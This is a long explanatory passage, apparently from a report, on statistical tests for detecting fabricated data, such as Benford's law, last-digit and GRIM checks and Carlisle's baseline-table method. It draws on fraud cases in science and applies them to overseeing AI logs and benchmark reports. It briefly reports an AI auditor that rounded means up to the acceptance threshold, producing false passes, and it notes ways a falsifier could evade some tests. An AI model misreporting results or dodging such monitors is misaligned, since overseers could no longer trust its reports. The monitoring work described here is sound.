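The scores are identical in both columns, so the verdict depends entirely on the null model. The simple model also errs in a predictable direction. If item i has probability pᵢ of success and the average probability is p, the variance of the total over n independent items is

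np(1 − p) − Σ(pᵢ − p)²

The second term is zero when all the items are equally hard and positive otherwise, so differences in difficulty can only reduce the variance. In the example, they remove 18.5 of the original 21. Assuming equal difficulty therefore makes it easier to accuse an honest developer, unlike Simonsohn's assumption of equal standard deviations, which made it harder to accuse Sanna.

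Results for individual items would help the overseer choose a better model. If the second model is right, the same 65 items should be correct in every run and the same 25 wrong. Item results taken only from the developer's logs may be unreliable, because someone who invented the totals could have invented the item results to match. It would be safer to measure each item's difficulty in runs that the overseer controls.

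The better model also makes the test less sensitive. Invented scores with a standard deviation of 1 point would raise a flag under the first model but pass under the second (last row of the table). One remedy is to draw a fresh random set of 100 items from a large pool for each run. Some sets will then be easier than others by chance, and the expected standard deviation returns to 4.58 points, whatever the mix of easy and hard items in the pool. A reported standard deviation of 1.5 points would then be very suspicious.

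Errors that occur together have the opposite effect and raise the variance between runs. For example, a faulty server might make a system fail thirty items in one run. A test that assumes independent items does not account for this extra variance, so a developer could pass it with invented scores that would look far too steady to anyone who knew about the server.

### Readings in time order

The order of entries in telemetry and action logs contains information that the average and standard deviation don't capture. Shuffling a day's temperature readings would leave both figures unchanged but produce a record that no real chip could generate.

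One simple test counts reversals, which are readings higher than both of their neighbours or lower than both. Among three independent readings, the middle one is the highest or the lowest two times out of three. A series of 100 independent readings should therefore contain about 65 reversals, with a standard deviation of about 4. A series with only 50 would be too smooth, because independent readings would produce so few reversals only once in several thousand series. A falsifier might create such a series by drawing a curve through a few chosen points.

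Independence is a poor null model for temperature, though, because a chip takes time to heat up and cool down, so each reading resembles the one before it. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by one step. In a standard model with an autocorrelation of 0.9, each reading's departure from the average is 90% of the previous departure plus random noise. Under this model, the expected number of reversals falls to about 51, so the series with 50 reversals would be normal.

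Too little autocorrelation can also give a falsifier away. Someone who draws each temperature separately from a random-number generator can match the average, the standard deviation and even the shape of the distribution, but consecutive readings will be unrelated. In a series of 400 such readings, the autocorrelation would usually fall within 0.1 of zero, so an overseer could easily distinguish it from an honest series with a value of 0.9. The comparison has to use the same sampling rate, since temperatures taken an hour apart may have little connection even in an honest record. (For investment returns the warning sign is usually the reverse, because honest monthly returns tend to be less smooth than invented ones.)

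People who make up sequences by hand tend to make a different mistake. According to Discover, they avoid repeating a digit several times in a row because true randomness does not look random enough to them. If they also avoid long rises and falls, their series may reverse direction too often, and a test for smoothness alone would miss the problem.

Intervals between events can be too even as well. If requests reach an AI system independently and at a steady average rate, the number per minute has a variance equal to its mean. Suppose a log shows an average of 10 requests a minute over 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1. The chi-square statistic is 19 × 1 / 10 = 1.9 on 19 degrees of freedom, and the probability of a value that low or lower is about 2 in 10 million. A script that faked the log by adding an entry about every six seconds could produce this pattern, but so could an ordinary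 queue that releases requests at a fixed pace. To tell them apart, the overseer would have to find out how the queue was set up.

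## What do digits, repeated values and impossible averages reveal?

Someone who invents a table of numbers may get the averages and scatter right but still make mistakes in the digits. Most people who make up a number think about its size and pay less attention to its first and last digits, whether it has appeared before, or whether an average is possible for the number of entries. Investigators have developed a test for each of these.

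### First digits

In many collections of numbers, more values begin with 1 than with any other digit. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in the 1880s while using printed tables of logarithms. As Crone and Green recount, the physicist Frank Benford confirmed it 57 years later with 20,229 values from 22 fields, including river lengths and death rates. Benford's law gives the expected share of values whose first digit is d:

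P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The share is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9.

*On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* explains the pattern through steady growth. A quantity that grows by 10% a day takes about 7.3 days to get from 100 to 200, but only 1.1 days to get from 900 to 1,000, and then another 7.3 days to reach 2,000. Over each tenfold increase, its first digit is 1 for 30.1% of the time, as the law predicts. Multiplying several quantities has a similar effect only if they vary widely. *Arithmetical Tugs of War and Benford's Law* (2014) simulated multiplying a number between 5 and 11 by another between 8 and 31, and the first digits of the products were far from the law's predictions.

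Hill (2020), in *A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law*, proved that data spanning a single factor of ten can follow the law, although many guides require several orders of magnitude. Data with a narrower range cannot fit, because some digits are missing. A chip whose temperature stays between 60 and 85 degrees will never produce a reading that starts with 1, so even an untampered log would fail the test completely. A wide range doesn't guarantee a fit either, since numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1,000,000 start with each digit equally often.

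Crone and Green add that the test needs at least 250 values without heavy rounding. If the first digits of 250 values were spread evenly, the chi-square statistic would be about 100, whereas it averages 8 for data that follow Benford's law. Lesperance, Reed and colleagues (2016) found in *Assessing Conformance with Benford's Law* that checking each digit separately rejects honest data too often, so it is better to test all nine together.

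According to Crone and Green, Benford's law failed to detect meaningless numbers that people had made up in early experiments, but it did detect invented regression coefficients in a later one. They expect it to be of little use in psychology, where few datasets meet its conditions.

AI logs may suit Benford's law better. Task durations that range from a fraction of a second to several hours are good candidates, as are the sizes of files an agent transfers. Benchmark scores are not, because they are "bounded and often discrete", as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) puts it. There is also no reason to expect assigned numbers, such as process IDs, to follow the law. Limits can distort first digits too. If a system stops every task after 600 seconds, many durations will begin with 6. Before applying the test, an overseer should check that trusted logs from similar work follow the law.

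### Last digits and the radiobiology case

Last digits should usually be spread evenly. If a machine counts 4,317 cells, nothing in the biology favours a final 7 over a final 6, so each digit should end about 10% of the counts in a long list. But a 1995 study by Mosimann and colleagues, cited by the Embassy of Good Science, found that most people cannot generate random digits when they fabricate data.

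Last digits are spread evenly only when the instrument is precise enough to measure them, nobody rounds them, and the readings vary by many units in the last place. For bell-shaped data, a standard deviation of five of these units makes the digits almost equally common. With a standard deviation of three units, the most common digit can appear about twice as often as the rarest, even in a genuine record.

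Pitt and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data*, used a last-digit test and two others to examine about ten years of notebooks from one laboratory. Its researchers exposed hamster cells to radioactive substances and measured how many survived. They copied cell counts by hand from a counting machine's display. They also grew surviving cells in dishes and, about a week later, counted the colonies by eye. Most counts came in threes because the researchers usually prepared three samples of each kind.

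One worker, a research teaching specialist, stood out from nine colleagues who had followed the same or similar procedures.

| Measure | Expected in honest data | Specialist | Nine colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square for last digits, machine counts | 9 | 456.4 | 16.0 |
| Chi-square for last digits, colony counts | 9 | 200.7 | 1.65 |
| Machine counts whose last two digits are equal | 10% | 12.3% | 9.9% |
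| Colony triples that contain their own average | 16–19% | 51% | 19% |
| Machine-count triples that contain their own average | 4–6% | 10% | 4% |

Of the specialist's 5,155 machine counts, 730 ended in 2 and only 335 ended in 4, when about 516 should have ended in each digit. The specialist had recorded more data than the specialist's colleagues, and a larger sample makes unevenness easier to detect. Pitt and colleagues therefore drew 314 of the specialist's digits at random, matching the smallest comparison set of machine counts, and repeated this 100,000 times. Every draw failed the test at p < 0.00001.

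If someone invented the counts, they might have started with the average they wanted, because the average of three dishes determines the result of the experiment. The easiest way to reach an average of 50 is to write down 50 and then add and subtract the same amount, giving 43, 50 and 57. Genuine triples sometimes contain their own rounded average by chance. Pitt and colleagues calculated how often this should happen for counts of each size. They expected about 220 cases among the specialist's 1,343 colony triples, with a standard deviation of 13, but found 690.

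They designed this test only after noticing the odd triples, which weakens the evidence. The colleagues' data largely make up for that because the same test found nothing unusual in them. The comparison is imperfect, though, since few colleagues were running experiments while the specialist worked in the laboratory. In a separate test, the last digits of the colleagues' colony counts were so evenly distributed that chance would produce digits this even only about once in 250 data sets. One such result among so many tests isn't alarming, but a left-tail test on that set alone could have cast suspicion on the wrong people.

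Pitt and colleagues concluded that the specialist had not obtained data in the same way as the others. Their paper reports no official finding of misconduct. They recommended that counting machines record their readings in a form that nobody can alter, such as a printout.

In AI monitoring, the last-digit test suits response times in milliseconds and power readings, provided the sensor is precise enough to measure the last digit it reports. It does not suit steady temperatures in whole degrees or memory allocated in fixed blocks. It also does not suit scores on a 40-item benchmark, because each item is worth 2.5 points and every percentage ends in 0 or 5. Even where the test applies, a falsifier can pass it by taking the digits from a random-number generator, although a language model that writes the numbers itself may not use each digit equally often.

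The test on triples could be more useful, since machine-learning researchers often repeat a training run three times. If the noise is bell-shaped, the middle score should fall about 22% of the time in the central fifth of the gap between the lowest and highest. In 100 independent triples, 40 such cases would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The scores need enough decimal places, because coarse rounding creates ties.

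### Values that repeat too often

A falsifier may also reuse whole values. Simonsohn, whose simulations exposed the Sanna and Smeesters papers, devised a test for this while examining a psychology paper on hand sanitizer in Chinese factories. In two of the paper's experiments, staff measured workers' sanitizer use to a hundredth of a gram. There are 8,000 possible values between 20 and 100 grams, yet 58.35, 58.36 and 58.38 each appeared eight times in one experiment.

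Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, first measured how much the values repeat. For each entry, he counted how many times its value appeared in the data, and then averaged these counts. In the list 11, 15, 15, the counts are 1, 2 and 2, so the average frequency is 5/3, or 1.67. If fᵢ is the number of times that distinct value i appears, the formula is

average frequency = Σfᵢ² / Σfᵢ

He then estimated how much repetition honest data would contain by splitting each weight into whole grams and decimals and shuffling the decimals among the entries. For example, 52.45 and 61.30 might become 52.30 and 61.45. Shuffling keeps the overall distribution of weights and the frequency of every decimal, but breaks any link between a weight's whole grams and its decimals. If the decimals are random, values should repeat about as often in the shuffled data as in the original. Because both datasets contain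 the same last digits, an uneven spread of those digits cannot by itself cause the test to flag the data.

Simonsohn repeated the shuffle many times and compared the results with the real data. Only 23 of 10,000 shuffles produced as much repetition as the first experiment contained. For the second experiment, the chance of a shuffle matching the repetition in the real data was below one in a million.

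He checked the method on two placebo datasets, which he expected to be free of tampering. One was from a biology study that weighed carcasses to the same precision, and the other was a computer simulation with the same size, average and standard deviation as the second sanitizer experiment. The method flagged neither. Two placebos are too few to establish a false-positive rate, but they show that precise weights can pass.

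Rounding could have been an innocent explanation, but the most common values, such as 53.29, were not round numbers. Heavier weights also tended to have slightly lower decimals, which violates the assumption behind the shuffle. Simonsohn therefore repeated the test on weights between 45 and 75 grams, where he found no such link, and the odds were still below one in a million.

He also found that decimals common in one experiment tended to be common in the other (r = 0.54). The experiments took place three years apart in different factories with different scales, so honest measurement should have produced no correlation. The paper had already failed a last-digit test, and its authors had published a correction. After reading a draft of Simonsohn's new analysis, the first two authors asked the journal to retract the paper.

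Number bunching could help detect replay within a single log. If an operator copies 1,000 distinct, very precise power readings into a later part of the same log, each of those readings appears twice. The originals and copies together then have an average frequency of 2, and shuffling their decimals would break up many of the pairs.

The shuffling test does not suit counts, ratings or temperatures in whole degrees, because honest values of these kinds repeat often and have no random decimals to shuffle. Precise telemetry can also repeat innocently, for example when a program reads a sensor faster than the sensor updates and records the same value several times in a row. An overseer would need to remove these extra readings first, or the test would flag repeats caused by the program's timing.

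### Averages that cannot exist

The average of a set of whole numbers can take only certain values. Suppose 20 people answer a question on a whole-number scale and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. Their answers would have to add up to 20 × 3.47 = 69.4, but whole numbers always add up to a whole number. The nearest possible means are 3.45, from a total of 69, and 3.50, from a total of 70.

The same check works on a benchmark of 40 items marked right or wrong. A score of 73.1% would require 29.24 correct answers. With 29 correct the score is 72.5%, and with 30 it is 75.0%.

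This is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised for psychology papers. It needs no null model because it tests whether a number is possible, not whether it is likely. It works best on small samples. With 20 answers, 80 of the 100 two-decimal endings are impossible, so the test would catch most means that someone made up. Crone and Green report that it stops working above about 100 answers. For percentages with one decimal place, the limit is 1,000 items.

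Brown and Heathers applied GRIM to articles from several psychology journals. According to Crone and Green, around half of the articles had at least one impossible mean and 20% had more than one. Brown and Heathers contacted the researchers behind nine papers, which led to corrections. Fraud on that scale is very unlikely, and Crone and Green think that an impossible mean usually reflects carelessness. Someone may have mistyped a digit, rounded incorrectly or left out people who skipped the question.

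There are many more ways to get the number of items wrong in AI evaluations. The 73.1% that is impossible for a single run is possible as the average of four runs, since 117 correct answers out of 160 is 73.125%. Crashed or blocked tasks also change the number of items. *Theoria* (2026) describes an evaluation of 200 mathematics, science and humanities problems, in which nine crashed and content filters blocked six. Two AI graders agreed on 184 of the remaining 185, or 99.46%. The paper gives all these figures, but an overseer who knew only that there were 200 problems would wrongly call this percentage impossible.

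Partial credit changes the calculation again. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests how well language models reason about causes, scores each challenge as a share of the maximum points, so the number of questions is the wrong divisor. GRIM suits the accuracy scores in *SleuthBench* (2026) much better, because only fully correct answers count and runs that reach a limit stay in the total as failures. Many papers do not give enough detail to tell whether GRIM suits their scores. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found that when a model gives a rambling answer, part of its benchmark score can depend on a grading rule that no paper had written down.

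If an evaluation report includes the individual scores, an overseer can recompute the average. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor that graded research files on several qualities and reported an overall mean. In 17 of 23 reports, it had rounded the mean up to the acceptance threshold. It may have been biased towards generous grades, but the rounding produced false passes. The paper recommends having ordinary software compute the verdict from the auditor's findings.

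### Extensions to other statistics

GRIMMER extends the test to standard deviations. Suppose 20 whole-number answers have a reported mean of 3.45 and a reported standard deviation of 1.20. The answers must then add up to 69, and their squares must add up to between 265.2 and 265.6, after allowing for rounding. Squares of whole numbers always add up to a whole number, so a standard deviation of 1.20 is impossible.

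A standard deviation of 1.21 is impossible for a different reason. It would make the squares of the answers add up to 266, a whole number, but an even one. The answers themselves add up to an odd number. Because odd numbers have odd squares and even numbers have even squares, the squares must also add up to an odd number. The nearest possible standard deviations are 1.19 and 1.23.

SPRITE, another extension, builds sets of individual values that match a reported mean and standard deviation. It can show that an arithmetically possible average implies absurd data. Investigators used all three methods on papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab. Crone and Green report that GRIM, GRIMMER and other checks found at least 150 errors and impossibilities in four papers. In another study, SPRITE results suggested that some children aged three to five must have eaten 46 or more carrots. Journals retracted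 15 of the laboratory's studies, partly because of these tests. SPRITE finds only some of the datasets that fit, so Crone and Green advise against using it alone.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents a similar test for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as healthy and ill. Papers often report accuracy, sensitivity (the share of ill people identified) and specificity (the share of healthy people identified). All three are calculated from the same whole-number counts, so they must be consistent. The test checks whether any set of counts could produce all the reported scores.

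One paper on predicting premature birth reported a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447. The original dataset had 38 premature births and 262 others. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of cases in each class:

(38 × 0.9139 + 262 × 0.9733) / 300 = 0.966

This is well above the reported accuracy. The researchers had split the data into five parts and averaged the results, which could shift the figure slightly, so Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of distributing the two classes among the parts. None produced the reported scores.

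The paper also mentioned artificial cases that raised the number of premature births to 244. Using 244 instead of 38 in the formula gives 0.9447, exactly as reported. The researchers had apparently included the artificial cases in the test as well as in the training data. Because these cases closely resembled real ones, the program was partly tested on what it had already learned. The misleading scores came from a flawed method rather than invented numbers.

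Fazekas and Kovács describe their test as having no false positives, which is true only in the sense that a flag always means that either the scores or the assumed set-up is wrong. Their earlier analysis of 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal photographs shows how easily the set-up can cause the problem. Some teams scored every pixel in the image and others scored only those inside the circular area that shows the eye, often without saying which. About 30% of the scores were impossible under both methods, and each of the rest fitted only one of them.

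To apply these tests to an AI system's results, an overseer needs to know the number of items in each class, the scoring rules and how the developer averaged the runs. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes free software for the checks, lists the scores, their rounding and the experimental set-up as required inputs. A table of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity on a fixed test set often gives enough information for the tests, while a leaderboard with one average over many benchmarks rarely does.

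## What have the tests found in clinical trials?

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the treatment being tested or a comparison, such as a placebo or another treatment. This provides a null model, because the groups should differ only by chance before treatment starts. Most papers include a baseline table, which gives the mean and standard deviation of each group's age, weight and other characteristics. Someone who invents a trial has to invent this table too, and may make the groups too similar.

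### Carlisle's method

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, devised the best-known test of baseline tables. It starts with a p-value for the difference between the groups on each characteristic. As in the reversed Fisher test, p-values from honest data should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the groups' averages are nearly identical.

The next step combines the individual p-values into one. As *On the incorrect use of Carlisle’s method for dichotomous variables* (2022) explains, a combined value very close to 0 means the groups differ too much, and a value very close to 1 means they are too alike. Either result makes the trial suspicious.

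A common way to combine the values is Stouffer's method. It converts each p-value to a z-score, which is 0 for a p-value of 0.5 and rises as the p-value approaches 1. It then adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of how many there are. Here is an invented trial with 50 patients in each group:

| Characteristic | Group A average | Group B average | Standard deviation | p-value | z-score |
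|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 54.1 | 54.3 | 12 | 0.934 | 1.51 |
| Weight (kg) | 61.0 | 61.2 | 11 | 0.928 | 1.46 |
| Height (cm) | 158.3 | 158.1 | 8 | 0.901 | 1.29 |
| Blood pressure (mmHg) | 131.2 | 130.8 | 15 | 0.894 | 1.25 |
| Length of operation (minutes) | 84.6 | 84.9 | 20 | 0.940 | 1.56 |

Chance would typically make the average ages differ by about 2.4 years, but here they differ by 0.2. That would be unremarkable on its own, since about one honest trial in 15 would have average ages at least this close. But all five rows agree about equally well:

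(1.51 + 1.46 + 1.29 + 1.25 + 1.56) / √5 = 3.16

Honest trials would reach 3.16 only about 8 times in 10,000, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.9992.

The method works only on groups formed at random, which most AI logs don't contain. It could apply to a developer's report of a randomised experiment, such as one that randomly assigns each user request to an old or a new safety filter. The average request length should then differ between the two filters by about as much as chance would produce. But the test would catch only a falsifier who took the groups into account when making up the figures. If an AI system invented the length of every request without knowing which filter each request went to, the random split would still produce a normal difference.

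### Fujii and other repeat offenders

Yoshitaka Fujii, an anaesthetist at Toho University in Tokyo, published many trials of drugs that prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery. Other anaesthetists questioned his results in 2000, but people paid attention only after Carlisle reached much the same conclusion in 2012, according to Nautilus' *How the biggest fabricator in science got caught*. Carlisle's analysis helped persuade journal editors to ask Fujii's universities to investigate, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*.

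Dyer (2012), in *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers*, reported that the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists had concluded that Fujii faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011. The society found only three of the 212 papers it examined clearly reliable. Its committee also interviewed co-authors and looked for notebooks and patient records, so the verdict did not depend on statistics alone. Journals retracted 183 of Fujii's papers, a record until Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, overtook him. Retraction Watch put Boldt's total at 240 in *Now, 240*.

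Carlisle and a colleague later analysed 32 papers by Yuhji Saitoh, who had often worked with Fujii. Retraction Watch (2017) reports that this analysis helped prompt an inquiry into about 40 of Saitoh's publications, and that the inquiry found clear ethics violations in ten.

Evidence can become very strong when a checker pools many papers. A related analysis covered 33 trials published by the bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato and his colleagues, which yielded 513 baseline p-values. About 20% should have been above 0.8, but 52% were, and only 6% were below 0.2. If the p-values were independent, the probability of such an uneven spread was about 5 in 10⁸². Sato, who led the research, admitted fraud.

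In all these cases, the investigators already suspected the researcher and had dozens of papers to test. An overseer with a single short evaluation report would have much less evidence.

### Screening trials that nobody had accused

Carlisle next applied the method to 5,087 trials published between 2000 and 2015 in six anaesthesia journals, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If every trial were honest and the null model correct, 10% would have combined p-values within 0.05 of 0 or 1. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), the actual share was 15.2% among the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones.

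At a much stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, chance should have produced at most about one flag. Carlisle flagged 90 trials, 82 of them unretracted (1.6% of the unretracted trials) and eight retracted (11% of the retracted trials). Seven of those eight were by Fujii and his colleagues. The threshold missed about nine in ten of the retracted trials, but some of those may have had sound data, because journals also retract trials for lacking ethical approval.

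By July 2019, journals had retracted at least ten of the flagged trials and corrected six, according to Scientific American. The *New England Journal* checked its 11 flagged trials and found no fraud. CBS News' *Why a major study on the Mediterranean diet was retracted* reports that Carlisle was wrong about five of them and another five had labelling errors. The remaining trial had not assigned all its participants at random.

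In the five mislabelled papers, the researchers had confused standard deviations with standard errors, according to the editors' note quoted in Springston's *Researchers Revisit Landmark Nutrition Trial*. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. In a group of 100, reporting the standard error as the standard deviation makes the variation among patients look a tenth of its true size, so an ordinary difference between groups looks very large. The opposite mistake makes the groups look too similar.

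The trial with faulty randomisation was PREDIMED, a Spanish study of about 7,400 people that had linked a Mediterranean diet to a lower risk of heart disease. Its combined p-value was below 10⁻²¹. The researchers reviewed their records and found that one site had let other members of a household, such as a spouse, join without separate random assignment. Bastian (2018), in *A Mediterranean diet trial’s retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions*, puts the share of participants affected by randomisation faults at 21%. The journal retracted the paper in June 2018 and published a new analysis with similar conclusions.

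The null model was wrong for PREDIMED because the researchers had not followed their own procedure, and that was worth discovering. An AI overseer might similarly find that a supposedly random sample of tasks was not random.

The dispute over the screening was partly about tone. An editorial published alongside Carlisle's article used the word "miscreants", and the editor of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the flagged papers, called the article "ethically questionable". Klein, Yentis and Clyburn (2018), who edited or oversaw the journal *Anaesthesia*, replied that they screen every submitted trial but never reject one for its p-value alone. They ask for the original data first, and many flags turn out to come from the trial authors' mistakes.

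### What the patient data revealed

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Because the journal had requested original data, Carlisle had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and he judged that 67 of these (44%) contained false data. For the other 373 he had only the paper and its summary tables, and he found false data in six (2%).

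A spreadsheet offers far more to examine than a paper: a typical paper reported five baseline characteristics, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured the cells by value to make repeats visible, plotted each column in its original order, tested the last digits and recalculated the published results. One spreadsheet contained repeated sequences of numbers that he noticed only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors explained that a medical student had made up the data. In another spreadsheet, which had 536 rows, he found copied blocks only when he sorted the patients by age, height and weight, after the journal had published the trial.

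Summary tables occasionally revealed implausible data too. One paper without a spreadsheet reported 32 percentages based on patient counts, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4 billion.

Carlisle used his own judgement to classify data as "false". He included copied tables and figures, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values and incorrect calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were bad enough that he thought a journal would have retracted it. Of the 153 trials with spreadsheets, 40 (26%) were zombies. A later review describes the 26% as fabricated, but Carlisle's category also included errors caused by incompetence.

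He worked alone, knew who had written each paper, and was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before. He acknowledges that this could have increased any bias against particular countries. A second reader who did not know the authors' names or countries would have made the 44% figure more reliable.

The choice of trials also complicates the comparison with 2%. Until early 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that had raised suspicions. The journal then began routinely asking for them from seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, India and Egypt. About 43% of the 137 spreadsheets from this later period also contained false data, so suspicion about individual trials does not explain the high rate. But the seven countries may not be representative of other countries, and the 2% surely understates how many of the other trials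 were false.

The audit also provides a rough test of Carlisle's earlier method. The method flagged 12 of the 73 trials with false data (16%) and 13 of the 453 trials in which he found nothing false (about 3%). The 61 trials it missed had unremarkable baseline tables, with a combined p-value above 0.01. The 16% may be too high, because low p-values prompted most of the early requests for spreadsheets, which made him more likely to find false data in flagged trials.

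Carlisle found most of the false data by spotting copying, impossible values and faulty arithmetic, and a summary table hides nearly all of these. This is a strong argument for AI overseers to require the result of every task in every run, not just the average scores.

### Objections to the p-values

Carlisle's method assumes that a trial's baseline characteristics are independent, but tall people tend to weigh more and older people tend to have higher blood pressure. If one characteristic happens to match closely, related ones may too. If every pair of z-scores has a correlation of r, the combined score from k characteristics has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r, rather than the 1 that the method assumes. With five characteristics and an r of 0.2, the variance is 1.8, and a result with a calculated probability of 1 in 10,000 would really occur about once in 360 trials.

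Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, measured this effect by simulating collections of 31 properly randomised trials with 17 characteristics each, modelled on the Sato analysis. A test that should have flagged 5% of these collections flagged 7–9% when the characteristics had a correlation of 0.2, and 31–45% when the correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

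The team that had analysed Sato's trials replied with data from 13 of its own trials. In *Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions* (Bolland, Gamble and colleagues, 2019), 77% of the correlations between characteristics were between −0.2 and 0.2. For correlations this weak, Betensky and Chiou's figures show only a modest rise in false positives.

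Bolland and colleagues also simulated stronger correlations and found that the p-values remained evenly spread. This part of their reply is weaker because they pooled 100 simulations. Correlation makes the p-values within a single trial cluster, but the clusters fall in different places each time, so pooling evens them out. In *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, Bland (2013) looked at simulations one at a time, and the correlated p-values never looked evenly spread. Correlation is therefore a good reason to distrust a borderline flag, but it could hardly explain odds like those in the Sato case.

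Both sides agree that rounding can distort the p-values. If the invented trial above had reported its averages as whole numbers, all five pairs would have been identical, and each p-value would have been exactly 1. But about one honest trial in six with groups of this size would report the same whole-number average age for both groups. Bolland and colleagues therefore simulate the unrounded averages that could have been rounded to the reported ones. Carlisle calculates the p-value in several ways and keeps the one closest to 0.5, which favours the researcher.

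*Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (Barnett, 2023) compared two tests on simulated trials. One checks whether the p-values are evenly spread, as in the Sato analysis. The other is Barnett's own model, which measures how widely the differences between groups vary.

| Simulated trials | Flagged by the even-spread test | Flagged by Barnett's model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, little rounding | 6.0% | 0% |
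| Honest, strongly correlated | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Honest, heavily rounded | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Honest, few patients, yes/no data | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest, skewed data | 43.8% | 1.2% |
| Half the values copied between groups | 95.0% | 16.0% |

In the skewed data, a few patients had much larger values than the rest, as with lengths of hospital stays. Bolland and colleagues found no such problem with the skewed characteristics in their own trials, so the degree of skew probably matters. Carlisle designed his method for continuous measurements, such as age and weight. Adapting it to yes/no characteristics, such as whether a patient smokes, gives p-values that are wrong by orders of magnitude, according to *On the incorrect use of Carlisle’s method for dichotomous variables*.

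Barnett's model produces far fewer false alarms in most settings but misses 84% of the trials with copied values. It is hard to prove from one short table that groups are too similar, because a difference can't be smaller than zero, whereas a single very large difference is enough to show that groups are too far apart. Barnett suggests pooling several trials by the same author to improve detection.

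Barnett also ran the model on 2,245 published trials. It flagged 18.3% as too different and 3.6% as too similar, but many of the most extreme cases came from errors in reading the tables. In one, the program split a large number into two values at the comma. An automated test of AI logs could easily make the same kind of mistake.

### Comparing trials and hospitals

Trusted data can serve as the null model when theory does not supply one. In 2005 Al-Marzouki and colleagues compared data from a trial suspected of misconduct with data from one that nobody had questioned. According to the Embassy of Good Science's summary in *Are these data real?*, the comparison showed that the suspect data were fabricated. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) reports that the analysis included last digits. The trusted trial showed what the tests give on ordinary data, as the nine colleagues' data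 did in the radiobiology case. However, because there was only one trial on each side, differences in patients or equipment could explain some of the contrast.

A trial that runs at many hospitals allows a better comparison because they all follow the same protocol. Central statistical monitoring compares each hospital with the rest while the trial is under way. A hospital would stand out if its blood pressure readings varied half as much as those at other hospitals, or if its patients never missed an appointment.

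The chi-square test works much better with more patients. Suppose a hospital invents bell-shaped readings with half the usual standard deviation, and the monitor flags any hospital with a left-tail p-value below 0.001. The test would catch the hospital more than 99% of the time if it had 40 patients, but only about 13% if it had ten.

Testing many measurements at once also creates false alarms. A trial with 40 hospitals and 50 measurements involves 2,000 comparisons, so a threshold of 0.001 would produce about two false flags even if the hospitals were alike. Real hospitals differ in ordinary ways. One may have a single careful nurse who takes every reading, or may treat patients from a narrower age range. The monitor has to allow for these differences, which makes a small amount of fabrication harder to detect.

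*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial monitoring platform from CluePoints that compares the distribution of data across a trial's sites. This comparison is impossible in a trial with only one site. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration signed a three-year agreement with CluePoints to develop algorithms for overseeing trials.

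In a data centre, comparing each chip's telemetry with its neighbours' would help detect falsified readings from a few chips, but it could miss readings that one program had invented for every chip, because those could all agree with one another.

### Newer trustworthiness checks

Reviewers of medical evidence have more recently adopted tools that rely less on statistics. They combine the results of many trials, so one false trial can distort the advice doctors receive. Mo and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found 1,330 retracted trials in 4,095 combined analyses. The retracted trials changed the direction of the result in 8.4% of those analyses.

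INSPECT-SR, endorsed in October 2025, is a set of 21 checks for judging whether a trial is trustworthy. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, backed its development and recommends that reviewers use it before extracting any results. With an older tool, the Research Integrity Assessment, reviewers check whether a journal has retracted the trial, whether the researchers registered it in advance and obtained ethical approval, and whether the team and its results are plausible. When Cochrane reviewers applied this older tool to trials of the drug ivermectin, they excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which materially changed their conclusions. The remaining trials showed no clear effect on deaths.

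Checks of registration and ethical approval are harder to evade by making fabricated numbers consistent, because they depend on records held outside the trial team. But people still have to carry them out, and Mo and colleagues warn that a plausible fabrication can pass if reviewers rely on the checklist alone. They propose using software to check first for retractions, unregistered trials and changed outcomes, so that reviewers can reserve the slower statistical work for trials that still raise concerns. People would make the final decision, because wrongly flagging a sound trial can damage its authors' reputations and delay useful evidence.

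## What have the tests caught in finance?

Financial investigators can often compare a suspicious record with market prices that the suspect does not control. In the cases below, statistics led US regulators to some of the culprits. In the largest fraud, the statistical warnings were correct but regulators failed to follow them up.

### Madoff's steady returns

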